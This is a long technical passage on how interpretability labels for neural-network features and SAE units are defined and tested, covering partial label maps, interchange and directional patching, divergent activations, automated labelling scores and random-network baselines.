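Under the strictest policy, a map must cover every pattern and be right about all of them. No such map exists for this network, even if activations can't be negative. When b = 0, y equals 0.01a, which is positive for any a above 0, so every such pattern has to count as "different". By symmetry, the same holds for the second pair. But then a = 200 and b = 1 both count as "different", so the network should output 0. It outputs 0.01. In general, two unequal pairs get the right answer only if neither sum is more than 199 times the other. It would be unreasonable to require such a map for a trained network when none exists even for a network that people designed to implement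 the algorithm.

A label can cover far more than the patterns that occur, yet not cover every possible pattern. Suppose the map returns "same" when a pair's sum is 0, "different" when the sum is between 0.1 and 10, and nothing otherwise. Any two sums between 0.1 and 10 differ by at most a factor of 100, so the map is right wherever it applies, and it applies to both (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5).

A partial map therefore seems best, provided that researchers state its domain before they test the label. If they could exclude patterns afterwards, they could defend any label by declaring each failure to be outside the domain.

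### How published definitions differ

Researchers have not agreed on whether label maps may be partial. *Causal Abstraction* notes in a footnote that Beckers and Halpern (2019) required total maps, which assign a value to every activation pattern, while its own definition allows partial ones "for more flexibility". It also describes how to construct a map by running the network and the algorithm on each input and assigning the resulting pattern the value that the algorithm's variable takes. The map is undefined for patterns that no input produces. The construction fails if two inputs produce the same pattern but different values of the algorithm's variable. In that case the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network under that matching.

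In the paper's larger version of the equality task, each of the four objects is one of three shapes, and each shape is encoded as a pair of input activations. Even the map for inputs is partial, since a pair of numbers that encodes none of the shapes has no value. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. This gives 81² = 6,561 experiments that take one intermediate variable's value from another input, and 81³ = 531,441 that take both variables' values from two further inputs. The paper reports that its hand-built network matches the algorithm in all of them. This strong result does not extend to a pattern like (1, 1) for the units that encode one pair.

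Geiger and colleagues also allow partial maps, but their formula for the small network, "h₁ = h₂", returns a value for any two numbers. If the formula covers (1, 1), the algorithm predicts "same relation" when the second pair is equal, but the network outputs 0.02, so their claim that the network implements the algorithm is false. The claim is true if the formula applies only to patterns that inputs produce. A footnote in their paper supports this narrower reading, describing this kind of abstraction as concerned with interventions "constrained by what actually happens in the model on the input space".

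The written definition of Méloux and colleagues goes furthest in the other direction. Taken literally, it requires consistency for every activation pattern, with none of the gaps that their illustration leaves. No map for the equality network can meet this requirement.

An interchange intervention, also called patching, replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call an intervention "input-restricted" if its values come from running the network on some input, or from running it with other input-restricted interventions in place. A stronger notion allows any intervention on the algorithm, but they observe that practitioners typically use the input-restricted one.

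This restriction applies to each replaced part, not to the resulting pattern. Suppose an experimenter runs the equality network on an input where the second object is larger, which gives (0, 1), and then replaces h₁ alone with its value from an input where the first is larger. Both values come from genuine inputs, but together they make (1, 1). Input-restricted experiments never reach this pattern if h₁ and h₂ form a single variable, but they do if the two are separate variables, and an algorithm with those separate variables has to predict the result.

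The contradiction between the labels doesn't matter much here. Two algorithms could use "first is larger" and "second is larger" as separate variables, with one concluding "different" if either variable is true and the other only if exactly one is. They differ only when both are true, at (1, 1), and the network then behaves like the first. The causal claim "either of these being true leads to 'different'" is therefore correct even for this impossible combination, although the question of which object is larger has no correct answer there.

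### Where does a label's domain end?

In the equality network, anyone can list the reached patterns. For a large model, the list depends on which inputs count as permitted. A language model accepts any string of tokens, including gibberish, so a pattern that never occurs in ordinary text may still occur on some untried string. If researchers derive a label from news articles, a pattern they describe as never occurring may only be absent from news articles.

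In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) concluded that treating features as directions in activation space requires a "distribution of validity", a range within which a direction represents the right concept, which this view does not itself specify. On this view, the direction determines which concept is present, and the size of the activation determines only how strongly. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number should therefore leave the concepts unchanged. When they did this to an image classifier processing a picture of a cougar, its prediction changed to "cheetah".

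Their proposal relies on a ReLU unit being either on or off. The boundaries where later units switch on or off divide a layer's activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the later layers compute a linear function (plus a constant), so a direction should have a stable interpretation there, but that interpretation may change across a boundary. In the equality network, the pattern crosses the boundary where the output unit turns on when the first pair's sum exceeds 199 times the second pair's, and the label "different" stops working at the same boundary.

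That would base a label's domain on the network rather than on the researcher's choice of test inputs. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the layer that Black and colleagues illustrate has 40,768 dimensions. They expect neighbouring polytopes to behave similarly, so a useful domain would have to combine many polytopes, and researchers would still need a rule for when to stop combining them.

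### Contradictory patterns that do occur

The pattern (1, 1) is both contradictory and unreached, but a pattern can have one property without the other. In the same network, (3, 0) is unreached with 0/1 inputs, yet "first is larger" is consistent with not "second is larger". Superposition produces contradictory patterns that occur frequently.

Suppose a network tracks which of the five weekdays it is and represents each day as a direction in two dimensions, with the directions 72 degrees apart. When the text indicates that today is Monday, the activation pattern lies along the Monday direction. Its projection is 1 onto that direction and cos 72°, or about 0.31, onto each neighbouring one.

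| Directions present | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Tuesday and Friday | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.19 |

If a positive activation means that the label applies, then every Monday is also a Tuesday and a Friday. Unlike the pair labels, which could exclude (1, 1) from their domain, a label here cannot exclude this pattern, because the network normally produces it on Mondays.

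One way to resolve the contradiction is to attribute it to a wrong threshold. Black and colleagues describe how a network can apply a threshold itself. If a later unit subtracts a constant before its ReLU, it removes any interference that does not exceed the constant. With a constant of 0.4, the Monday reading becomes 0.6 and all the others become 0. A label map that uses the same threshold returns only Monday, so the labels no longer contradict each other.

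Combining units can also remove a contradiction. In another of Black and colleagues' examples, one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, someone who labels the first "cat ear" and the second "dog nose" would infer an animal with cat ears and a dog's nose. A later unit that activates only when both neurons are active can represent a car, because car wheels are the only thing both respond to.

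Thresholds don't help with every pattern, though. Suppose a text contains conflicting evidence about the date, and the network adds the Tuesday and Friday directions together. The sum points exactly along the Monday direction, with a length of 0.62. After the subtraction only Monday is left, with no visible contradiction, but the label is wrong because nothing in the text suggested Monday. A map that requires a Monday reading of at least 0.8 would avoid the mistake, but it would also exclude genuine Mondays that the network represents weakly. Networks can still work well despite such errors if two of these features are rarely present together, which is the sparsity condition that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. How often features are active on inputs outside their labels has to be measured.

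### Interventions that wake a dormant direction

Unreached patterns would be a curiosity if experimenters stayed away from them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a standard experiment can seem to confirm a label by creating one. Many researchers patch along a direction instead of replacing whole units. If h is the activation pattern on the present input, h′ the pattern on another input, and v a direction of length 1, the new pattern is

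h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)v

This replaces the activation's component along v with its value from the other input and leaves the component orthogonal to v unchanged. If the output changes as it would if the concept had changed, researchers often conclude that v represents the concept.

Makelov and colleagues' smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The units take the values u₁ = x, u₂ = 0 and u₃ = x, and the output is 0·u₁ + 2·u₂ + 1·u₃, which equals x. The input affects the output only through u₃. The first unit is "causally disconnected" because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is "dormant" because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

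Now we patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between u₁ and u₂. The pattern (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch picks up variation in the disconnected unit, u₁, and changes the output through the dormant unit, u₂. The direction seems to carry the value of x to the output because x′ would also have produced 5. But no input ever moves u₂, so (3, 2, 1) is an unreached pattern.

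They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, where the model has to track which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect, and found such a direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8. Earlier work on this circuit had found no significant contribution from that block. For comparison, they searched the residual stream, where they had independent evidence that the model carries information about the order of the names.

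They scored each patch by how far it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 0% means the preference did not change, and a score above 100% means the model on average preferred the other name. They also counted how often the model's answer flipped. To detect the effect, they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore and patched along what remained.

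| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all of the block's activations puts it in a state that a real sentence produces and does not help to change the answer, whereas replacing only one direction inside the block puts it in a mixed state and has a substantial effect. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, even though that part does nothing by itself. In the residual stream, most of the effect remains after the same removal.

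Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They saw such cases as facts about how networks distribute information over units, and thought methods ought to find them. They argued that real activations will usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part.

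To show this, they applied the detection test to u₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. They split its direction (0, 0, 1) into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so u₃ would fail the test too.

This calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is well below 1, but Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the patched pattern is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the whole effect returns. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here it removes the illusion. The test still can't distinguish the two directions, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction affects it. The supposedly illusory direction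 therefore leaves the same remainder, and both pass. The test can be informative in GPT-2, where the block has 3,072 units and its output has 768 dimensions, so different directions can leave different remainders.

Wu and colleagues' complaint about the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the patch flipped at most 4.2% of its answers. Wu and colleagues report flipping about 85% in their own work on another model, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The average preference they report is about 33 to 1, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. That is a real effect, but few researchers would have published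 a label because of it. The experiment is better evidence that dormant directions exist in a language model than that they have misled anyone.

The dispute is partly about which patterns a label has to cover. Wu and colleagues define the "data-induced submanifold" as the set of patterns that inputs can produce, and hold that researchers should care about variation along it. In the toy network, this set is the line of patterns (x, 0, x). They also say that interchange interventions stay on it by construction. The patch does take its values from patterns on the line, but the pattern it produces, (3, 2, 1), is not on the line. By their own standard, the success of that patch is weak evidence about how the network ordinarily computes.

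A patch that leaves the line is not necessarily misleading. Patching u₃ alone also produces a point, (1, 0, 5), that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because if the coordinates are rotated, the illusory direction takes over the role of u₃. They argue that this defence does not apply to GPT-2, where the new coordinates would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

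### Harmless and harmful unnatural activations

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that interventions commonly produce unnatural patterns. Part of their argument is geometric. If the natural patterns of two units fill a disc of radius r, combining one unit's value at the rightmost point with the other's value at the topmost point gives a pattern r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. They prove that enough patching of single coordinates will produce a pattern outside any natural region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the equality network, the natural patterns of the first pair are three corners of a square, and patching one unit produces the fourth.

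Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained models, using three common techniques: adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. Some experiments go much further, such as one they cite from 2025 in which Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by up to 15. Grant and colleagues stress that none of this makes such experiments invalid.

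They call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment does not check. The same divergence can be harmless to one claim and harmful to another. In the toy network, the natural pattern for x = 5 is (5, 0, 5), and the patched patterns (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) give the same output. Neither divergence matters for a claim about the output alone, but (3, 2, 1) is misleading for a claim about which unit carries the signal, because most of its output comes through a unit that is inactive on every input.

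Grant and colleagues added a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search that penalises unnatural activation patterns. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without making the interventions less accurate. On synthetic tasks, a variant that penalises only the causally relevant directions also improved accuracy on unfamiliar cases. They present this as an initial step because it reduces all divergence without distinguishing harmful from harmless.

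Distance from natural patterns cannot identify a misleading pattern either. In the toy network, the misleading pattern (3, 2, 1) is about 2.4 from the nearest pattern that an input produces, while the harmless (1, 0, 5) is about 2.8 away, so a researcher who kept only the closer one would keep the misleading one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) discusses how to classify divergences and identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. We can tell which pattern is misleading here only because we can read the mechanism from three weights.

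## How well do labels match the inputs that activate a feature?

A label can be wrong about what a feature responds to, even on ordinary text. An SAE may have more than a hundred thousand units, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. The researchers then score each label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on texts that weren't used to write it.

### From activating texts to a label

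Bills and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They asked GPT-4 for a short description of the pattern in passages where a neuron of the smaller model GPT-2 was active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SAE units and cut the cost of labeling a million of them to about $200.

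They begin by running a network on 10 million tokens of text and recording when each SAE unit is active. For each unit, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and list their activations. A language model reads the passages and proposes a label. In their illustration, one unit is active in phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. A language model then receives the label together with new passages and tries to work out where the unit is active. Researchers set this last task in several ways:

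| Score | What the scoring model does | How researchers compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | Correlation between predicted and actual activations |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | Share of correct decisions |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the active ones | Share of correct decisions |

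Bills and colleagues used simulation, which is expensive, so researchers usually apply it to a small set of texts that overrepresents strong activations. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing, which cost at most a fifth as much.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "return" only in texts about investment, and its label is "the word 'return'". The label will score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right word. It will score worse on detection if the test includes passages about return journeys, where the label wrongly implies that the feature is active. When people rated how well 81 labels described the features' activity, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

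As a typical example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing would give 0.5, and concludes that most of its labels are faithful.

### What a good score can hide

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens of a text that is a million tokens long, and its label is "legal terms". The text contains 2,000 legal terms, and the feature is active on 600 of them. If we treat the feature as a detector of legal terms, its precision is the share of its activations that are correct, which is 600/1,000, or 60%. Its recall is the share of legal terms that it detects, which is 600/2,000, or 30%. These figures are compatible with a perfect record among the strongest activations:

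| Activations counted | Legal terms among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 20 | 100% | 1% |
| Strongest 100 | 98 | 98% | 4.9% |
| Strongest 500 | 420 | 84% | 21% |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 30% |

Anyone who reads only the top 20 examples will find no mistake in the label.

Some papers swap precision and recall because they treat the label as a predictor of the feature's activity, rather than the feature as a detector. The 60% is then the label's recall and the 30% its precision. From here on, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of cases fitting the label in which the feature is active.

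Detection and fuzzing tests often use equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Suppose a scoring model that recognises legal terms perfectly sees 100 active tokens and 100 random inactive ones. It will be right about roughly 60 of the active tokens. It will probably be right about all 100 inactive tokens, because only 1,400 of the text's 999,000 inactive tokens are legal terms. The label would then score 0.80, above the medians just quoted. If the text contained 20,000 legal terms and the feature were still active on only 600 of them, the feature's recall would drop to 3%, but the label's score would only drop to 0.79.

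Such a score therefore measures precision but barely measures recall. To measure recall, researchers must find texts that fit the label and check whether the feature is active on them. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs refinement.

### Writing labels in a stricter language

A label must also be clear enough for two people to apply it in the same way. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-English labels with ones written in a small formal language that has three basic components. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word (such as "color", "colors" and "coloring"), and a "field" matches anything in a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". A label can join components in sequence, offer alternatives, make a component optional or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics.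 For example, the label for a politician's surname after a title is the field "political title" followed by the field "last name".

They had GPT-4o-mini label 100 SAE units per layer in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, both in this formal language and in English, using two established methods for the English labels. To test recall, they had a model write texts to fit each label and checked whether the unit was more active on these than on random texts. On this test, they showed that the formal labels were at most 5% worse than the English ones for all three sets of units. On the detection test, they could show this for only one set.

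The formal labels were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the English methods. When given different samples of the same feature's activity, the labelling model also produced identical labels more often with the formal method, 33.6% of the time against 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, since differently worded labels can mean the same thing, but they show how much the wording depends on which examples the model is given.

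In a user study, 24 AI experts read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. For 9 of the 12 features, they did at least as well with formal labels as with English ones. One feature was active on times followed by "p.m.", but a participant who read its English label thought it covered any time in the evening. Formal labels can also mislead. One used the field "musician" for a feature that responds to famous musicians, which wrongly suggests that the feature would be strongly active on "guitarist".

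The formal language also leaves some domains undefined. For example, it does not specify whether the symbol "fruit" covers "Fruit". The labelling model sometimes listed both forms and sometimes only one.

### Weak activations

Labels fit strong activations better than weak ones, partly because labelling systems are often given only the strong ones. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on the most strongly activating examples with labels based on examples from the whole activation range, for more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 inactive examples and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of that range. Labels from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts but missed more of the active ones, especially those with weaker activations. Labels from the whole range did better on weak activations, which a test using only strong ones would not have shown,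 but they were sometimes too broad to be informative.

Researchers could restrict a label to activations above some threshold. In the invented example, "legal terms" has a precision of 84% if it covers only the strongest 500 activations. Such a label is legitimate if they state the threshold in advance, but it leaves half of the feature's activations unlabeled. This matters if later layers respond to those activations.

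### A different label for every collection of texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on those that began with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences included several in which a character takes something out of a pocket or briefcase.

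Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

They also collected the sentences furthest along random directions in activation space, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. They suggest this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to lie close together at one edge of a collection's region, so they resemble each other whether or not the network uses that direction.

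A concept could still increase along a direction everywhere in the space. As a rough test, they counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This happened for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections, but for only 7.4% in both. About 6% would be expected in both if the results in the two collections were unrelated.

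"Events that begin with a date" may still correctly describe neuron 221's strongest activations on Wikipedia. Omitting "on Wikipedia" is a mistake, because the label applies only to a particular collection of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that this problem may be smaller for neurons that predict one particular next word, and when researchers draw examples from a varied corpus. The paper concedes that the problem could return if all of a neuron's top examples came from one part of the corpus.

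Paulo and colleagues found that changing the corpus had little effect on the scores of their labels but a large effect on which features were active at all. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in 10 million tokens of one corpus, compared with only 1% in another corpus closer to the SAE's training data. This method cannot label a feature that has no activating texts.

### Several concepts in one feature

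A feature may also respond to several concepts within one corpus. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each feature five labels. Its method, PRISM, sorts 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations into five clusters by meaning. A language model then labels each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. Earlier work had suggested that one neuron in GPT-2 XL might represent a single concept, but PRISM gave it labels for several, including quantities and indefinite articles.

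A language model wrote ten texts to fit each label, and the feature's activations on these were compared with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The label's score, called the AUC, is the probability that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a control text does, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Features | Earlier single-label method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
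|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE units | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues state that PRISM's best label outperforms the alternatives for every model and type of feature, but their figures show this only for neurons. The best of five labels would also tend to score higher than a single label even if all the labels were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. The gaps for neurons, 0.21 and 0.16, are large enough to suggest more than luck, and polysemantic neurons are expected under superposition. For SAE units, the figures don't support preferring five labels to one. The average label for a Gemma unit did worse than chance, meaning that texts written for the label usually activated the unit less than the control texts did.

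The researchers also choose the number of clusters. PRISM gives every feature five labels, even if the feature responds to only one concept. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar a feature's labels are, and count the feature as having one concept if the labels are nearly identical.

### Exceptions that another feature takes over

Besides being active on texts that don't fit its label, a feature can be inactive on texts that do. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAE units that seem to detect a word's first letter, which anyone can check. One unit for Gemma 2 2B was active on most words that begin with "s" but inactive on "short". A second unit, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

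The model still had the information that "short" begins with "s". The second unit's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction that a probe had found about a fifth as much as the main unit's did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed this component from the second unit, the unit no longer significantly affected the model's spelling of "short". They call this "feature absorption".

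The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation pattern for "short" is then s + t. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs both to be active at 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. If the second unit's direction is (s + t)/√2 instead, that unit alone can reproduce the pattern perfectly with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "starts with S" unit is inactive on "short".

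Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. A small SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter units with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones tended to have units with low precision and high recall.

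Absorption means that a single unit can need two labels. The encoder activates the unit on words that start with "s" other than "short", while the decoder determines what the unit adds to the reconstruction, which is "starts with S". Most automatic labels describe only when the unit is active.

### When does a misfit call for a better label?

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both a concept and a feature as sets of inputs. A label's misfit is then the number (or probability) of inputs that belong to one set but not the other. The misfit of "legal terms" is 1,800 tokens, made up of 400 other words that activate the feature and 1,400 legal terms that don't. A label that applies to no tokens would have a misfit of only 1,000, the number of tokens that activate the feature, so counting errors is not enough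 to choose a label.

Suppose the text contains 6,000 insurance terms, and 300 of the 400 unexplained activations are on them. Suppose also that most of the legal terms that activate the feature occur in contracts. Two other labels then become plausible. The last column gives each label's score on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens.

| Label | Tokens it fits | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | Score |
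|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 2,000 | 600 | 60% | 30% | 0.80 |
| Legal or insurance terms | 8,000 | 900 | 90% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Legal terms in contracts | 700 | 560 | 56% | 80% | 0.78 |

The broad label has the best score, but if a person uses it to guess where the feature is active, nearly nine out of ten guesses will be wrong. With the narrow label, four out of five will be right. Which label is better depends on its use. Explaining why a feature was active on a particular word requires high precision. Treating an inactive feature as a sign that a text contains no legal terms requires high recall, which is why Chanin and colleagues worry about using SAE units to monitor a model for bias or deception.

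Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activates a feature as a concept in itself, and they call a feature polysemantic when that concept matches no single concept in the human vocabulary. By this definition, some concept always fits the feature perfectly, but stating it may require listing every input. A longer label is useful if the exceptions to the short one follow a pattern that also holds in new texts, as with "can be a verb" in the BERT example. If the longer label only adds a list of exceptions already seen, it is more honest to keep the short label and report how often it fails.

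Some mismatches between a label and its inputs cannot be fixed by relabelling a single feature. A unit in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If the patterns for a concept are surrounded by patterns for other things, Zhang and colleagues' results imply that no single unit can be active on all of the concept's patterns and none of the others. A group of units may be able to separate them, because each unit can exclude patterns on a different side. "Starts with S" is also more accurate as a label for a group, if the group includes the units that activate on the exceptions instead.

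A TopK SAE keeps only the k units with the highest scores on each input. A unit labeled "legal terms" can be inactive on a legal term because k other units scored higher, so its activity depends on what else the input contains.

Sometimes it is right to give a feature no input label. Boggust and colleagues found that highly entangled features led to long lists of unrelated strings. Paulo and colleagues expect some features to have no simple description, and they treat a low score as the proper result for those features. They also describe a feature that has a detection score of only 0.6 but makes the model produce words about reputation. A label for its effect on the output may fit better than any label for its inputs.

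### Labels for random networks

Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions show that recognisable patterns can appear where there is no reason to expect a learned concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights, then labelled 100 units from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

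The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

A network with random weights still receives the same vector each time a word occurs, and it can preserve much of the difference between words. An SAE can therefore have a unit that is active on "short", and the label "the word 'short'" is correct for that unit. Heap and colleagues found that units in the random networks usually responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Fuzzing does not measure this difference, because a correct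 label for a single word can score as well as one for an abstract concept.

So the experiment shows that a high average score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the network learned. The labels on trained networks, and even those on random ones, could still be true.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, training could move each decoder direction only a limited distance from its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, in a single run with 200 units from each. The test gave the scoring model 50 active and 50 randomly chosen inactive texts per unit, and such a test is probably insensitive to low recall for the reasons given above.

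This baseline is less random than it may seem. An automatic label describes when a unit is active, which the encoder determines, and training could adjust the encoder freely. The decoder directions could also move considerably, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

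A version with a random, fixed encoder is a better test of input labels, because chance determines what each unit responds to, apart from its threshold. About 30% of those units had labels that scored above 0.7. We would expect a higher share if the labelling system could find a convincing label for anything, but 30% is high enough that a few impressive examples from an SAE prove little.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, yet three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all occurrences, so the SAEs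 missed less of the activity than the 7–9% recovery rate suggests. They still missed most of the features, and one could not tell this from how well they reconstructed the activations.

The researchers use their results to criticize how people evaluate SAEs, but they do not reject SAEs themselves. In repeated runs, fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better than the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, and a single unit from a fully trained SAE was a significantly better guide to a known concept in 21 of 30.

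Heap and colleagues recommend running random baselines routinely and measuring how abstract features are. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues' work on chess, which found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. A rare word in ordinary text often signals a particular concept, so even an untrained network can pass on useful distinctions from its input. A chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, depends on the whole position, so an SAE is much less likely to find it in an untrained network.

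## How can one test that the network uses what a label says?

A label can match a feature's inputs perfectly even if the network never uses the feature. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the label "the value of x" fits the first unit without error, but that unit is disconnected, so its activations have no effect on the network's output.

The same can happen in a language model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. The paper's method removes one property, such as each word's part of speech, from a model's representation of a text and passes what remains to the layer that predicts words. Checking whether the predictions change directly tests Harding's criterion of use. The experiments showed that a probe can read a property accurately even when the model does not rely on it for its predictions.

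A feature might predict a behavior without causing it because the two have a common cause. Joshi and colleagues consider activations that predict whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might represent another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. For example, violent vocabulary might trigger the refusal and separately activate a later feature. Someone could label that feature "refusal" and find that it predicts refusals well, but setting it to zero would not stop any of them.

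The label "the value of x" is still true of the toy unit if we read it only as a description of what the activation indicates about the input, but it is false if we read it as an explanation of the output.

### What each intervention can refute

| Intervention | What researchers do | What the label predicts | What counts against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set the feature to 0 or to its average | The network gets worse at tasks that need the concept, but not at others | Those tasks don't suffer, or all tasks suffer equally |
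| Steering | Raise the feature's activation | The output shifts towards the concept | The output shifts towards something else, or other features have the same effect |
| Interchange intervention | Give the feature its activation on another input | The output changes to the one that the other input's value of the concept implies | The output stays the same or changes to something else |

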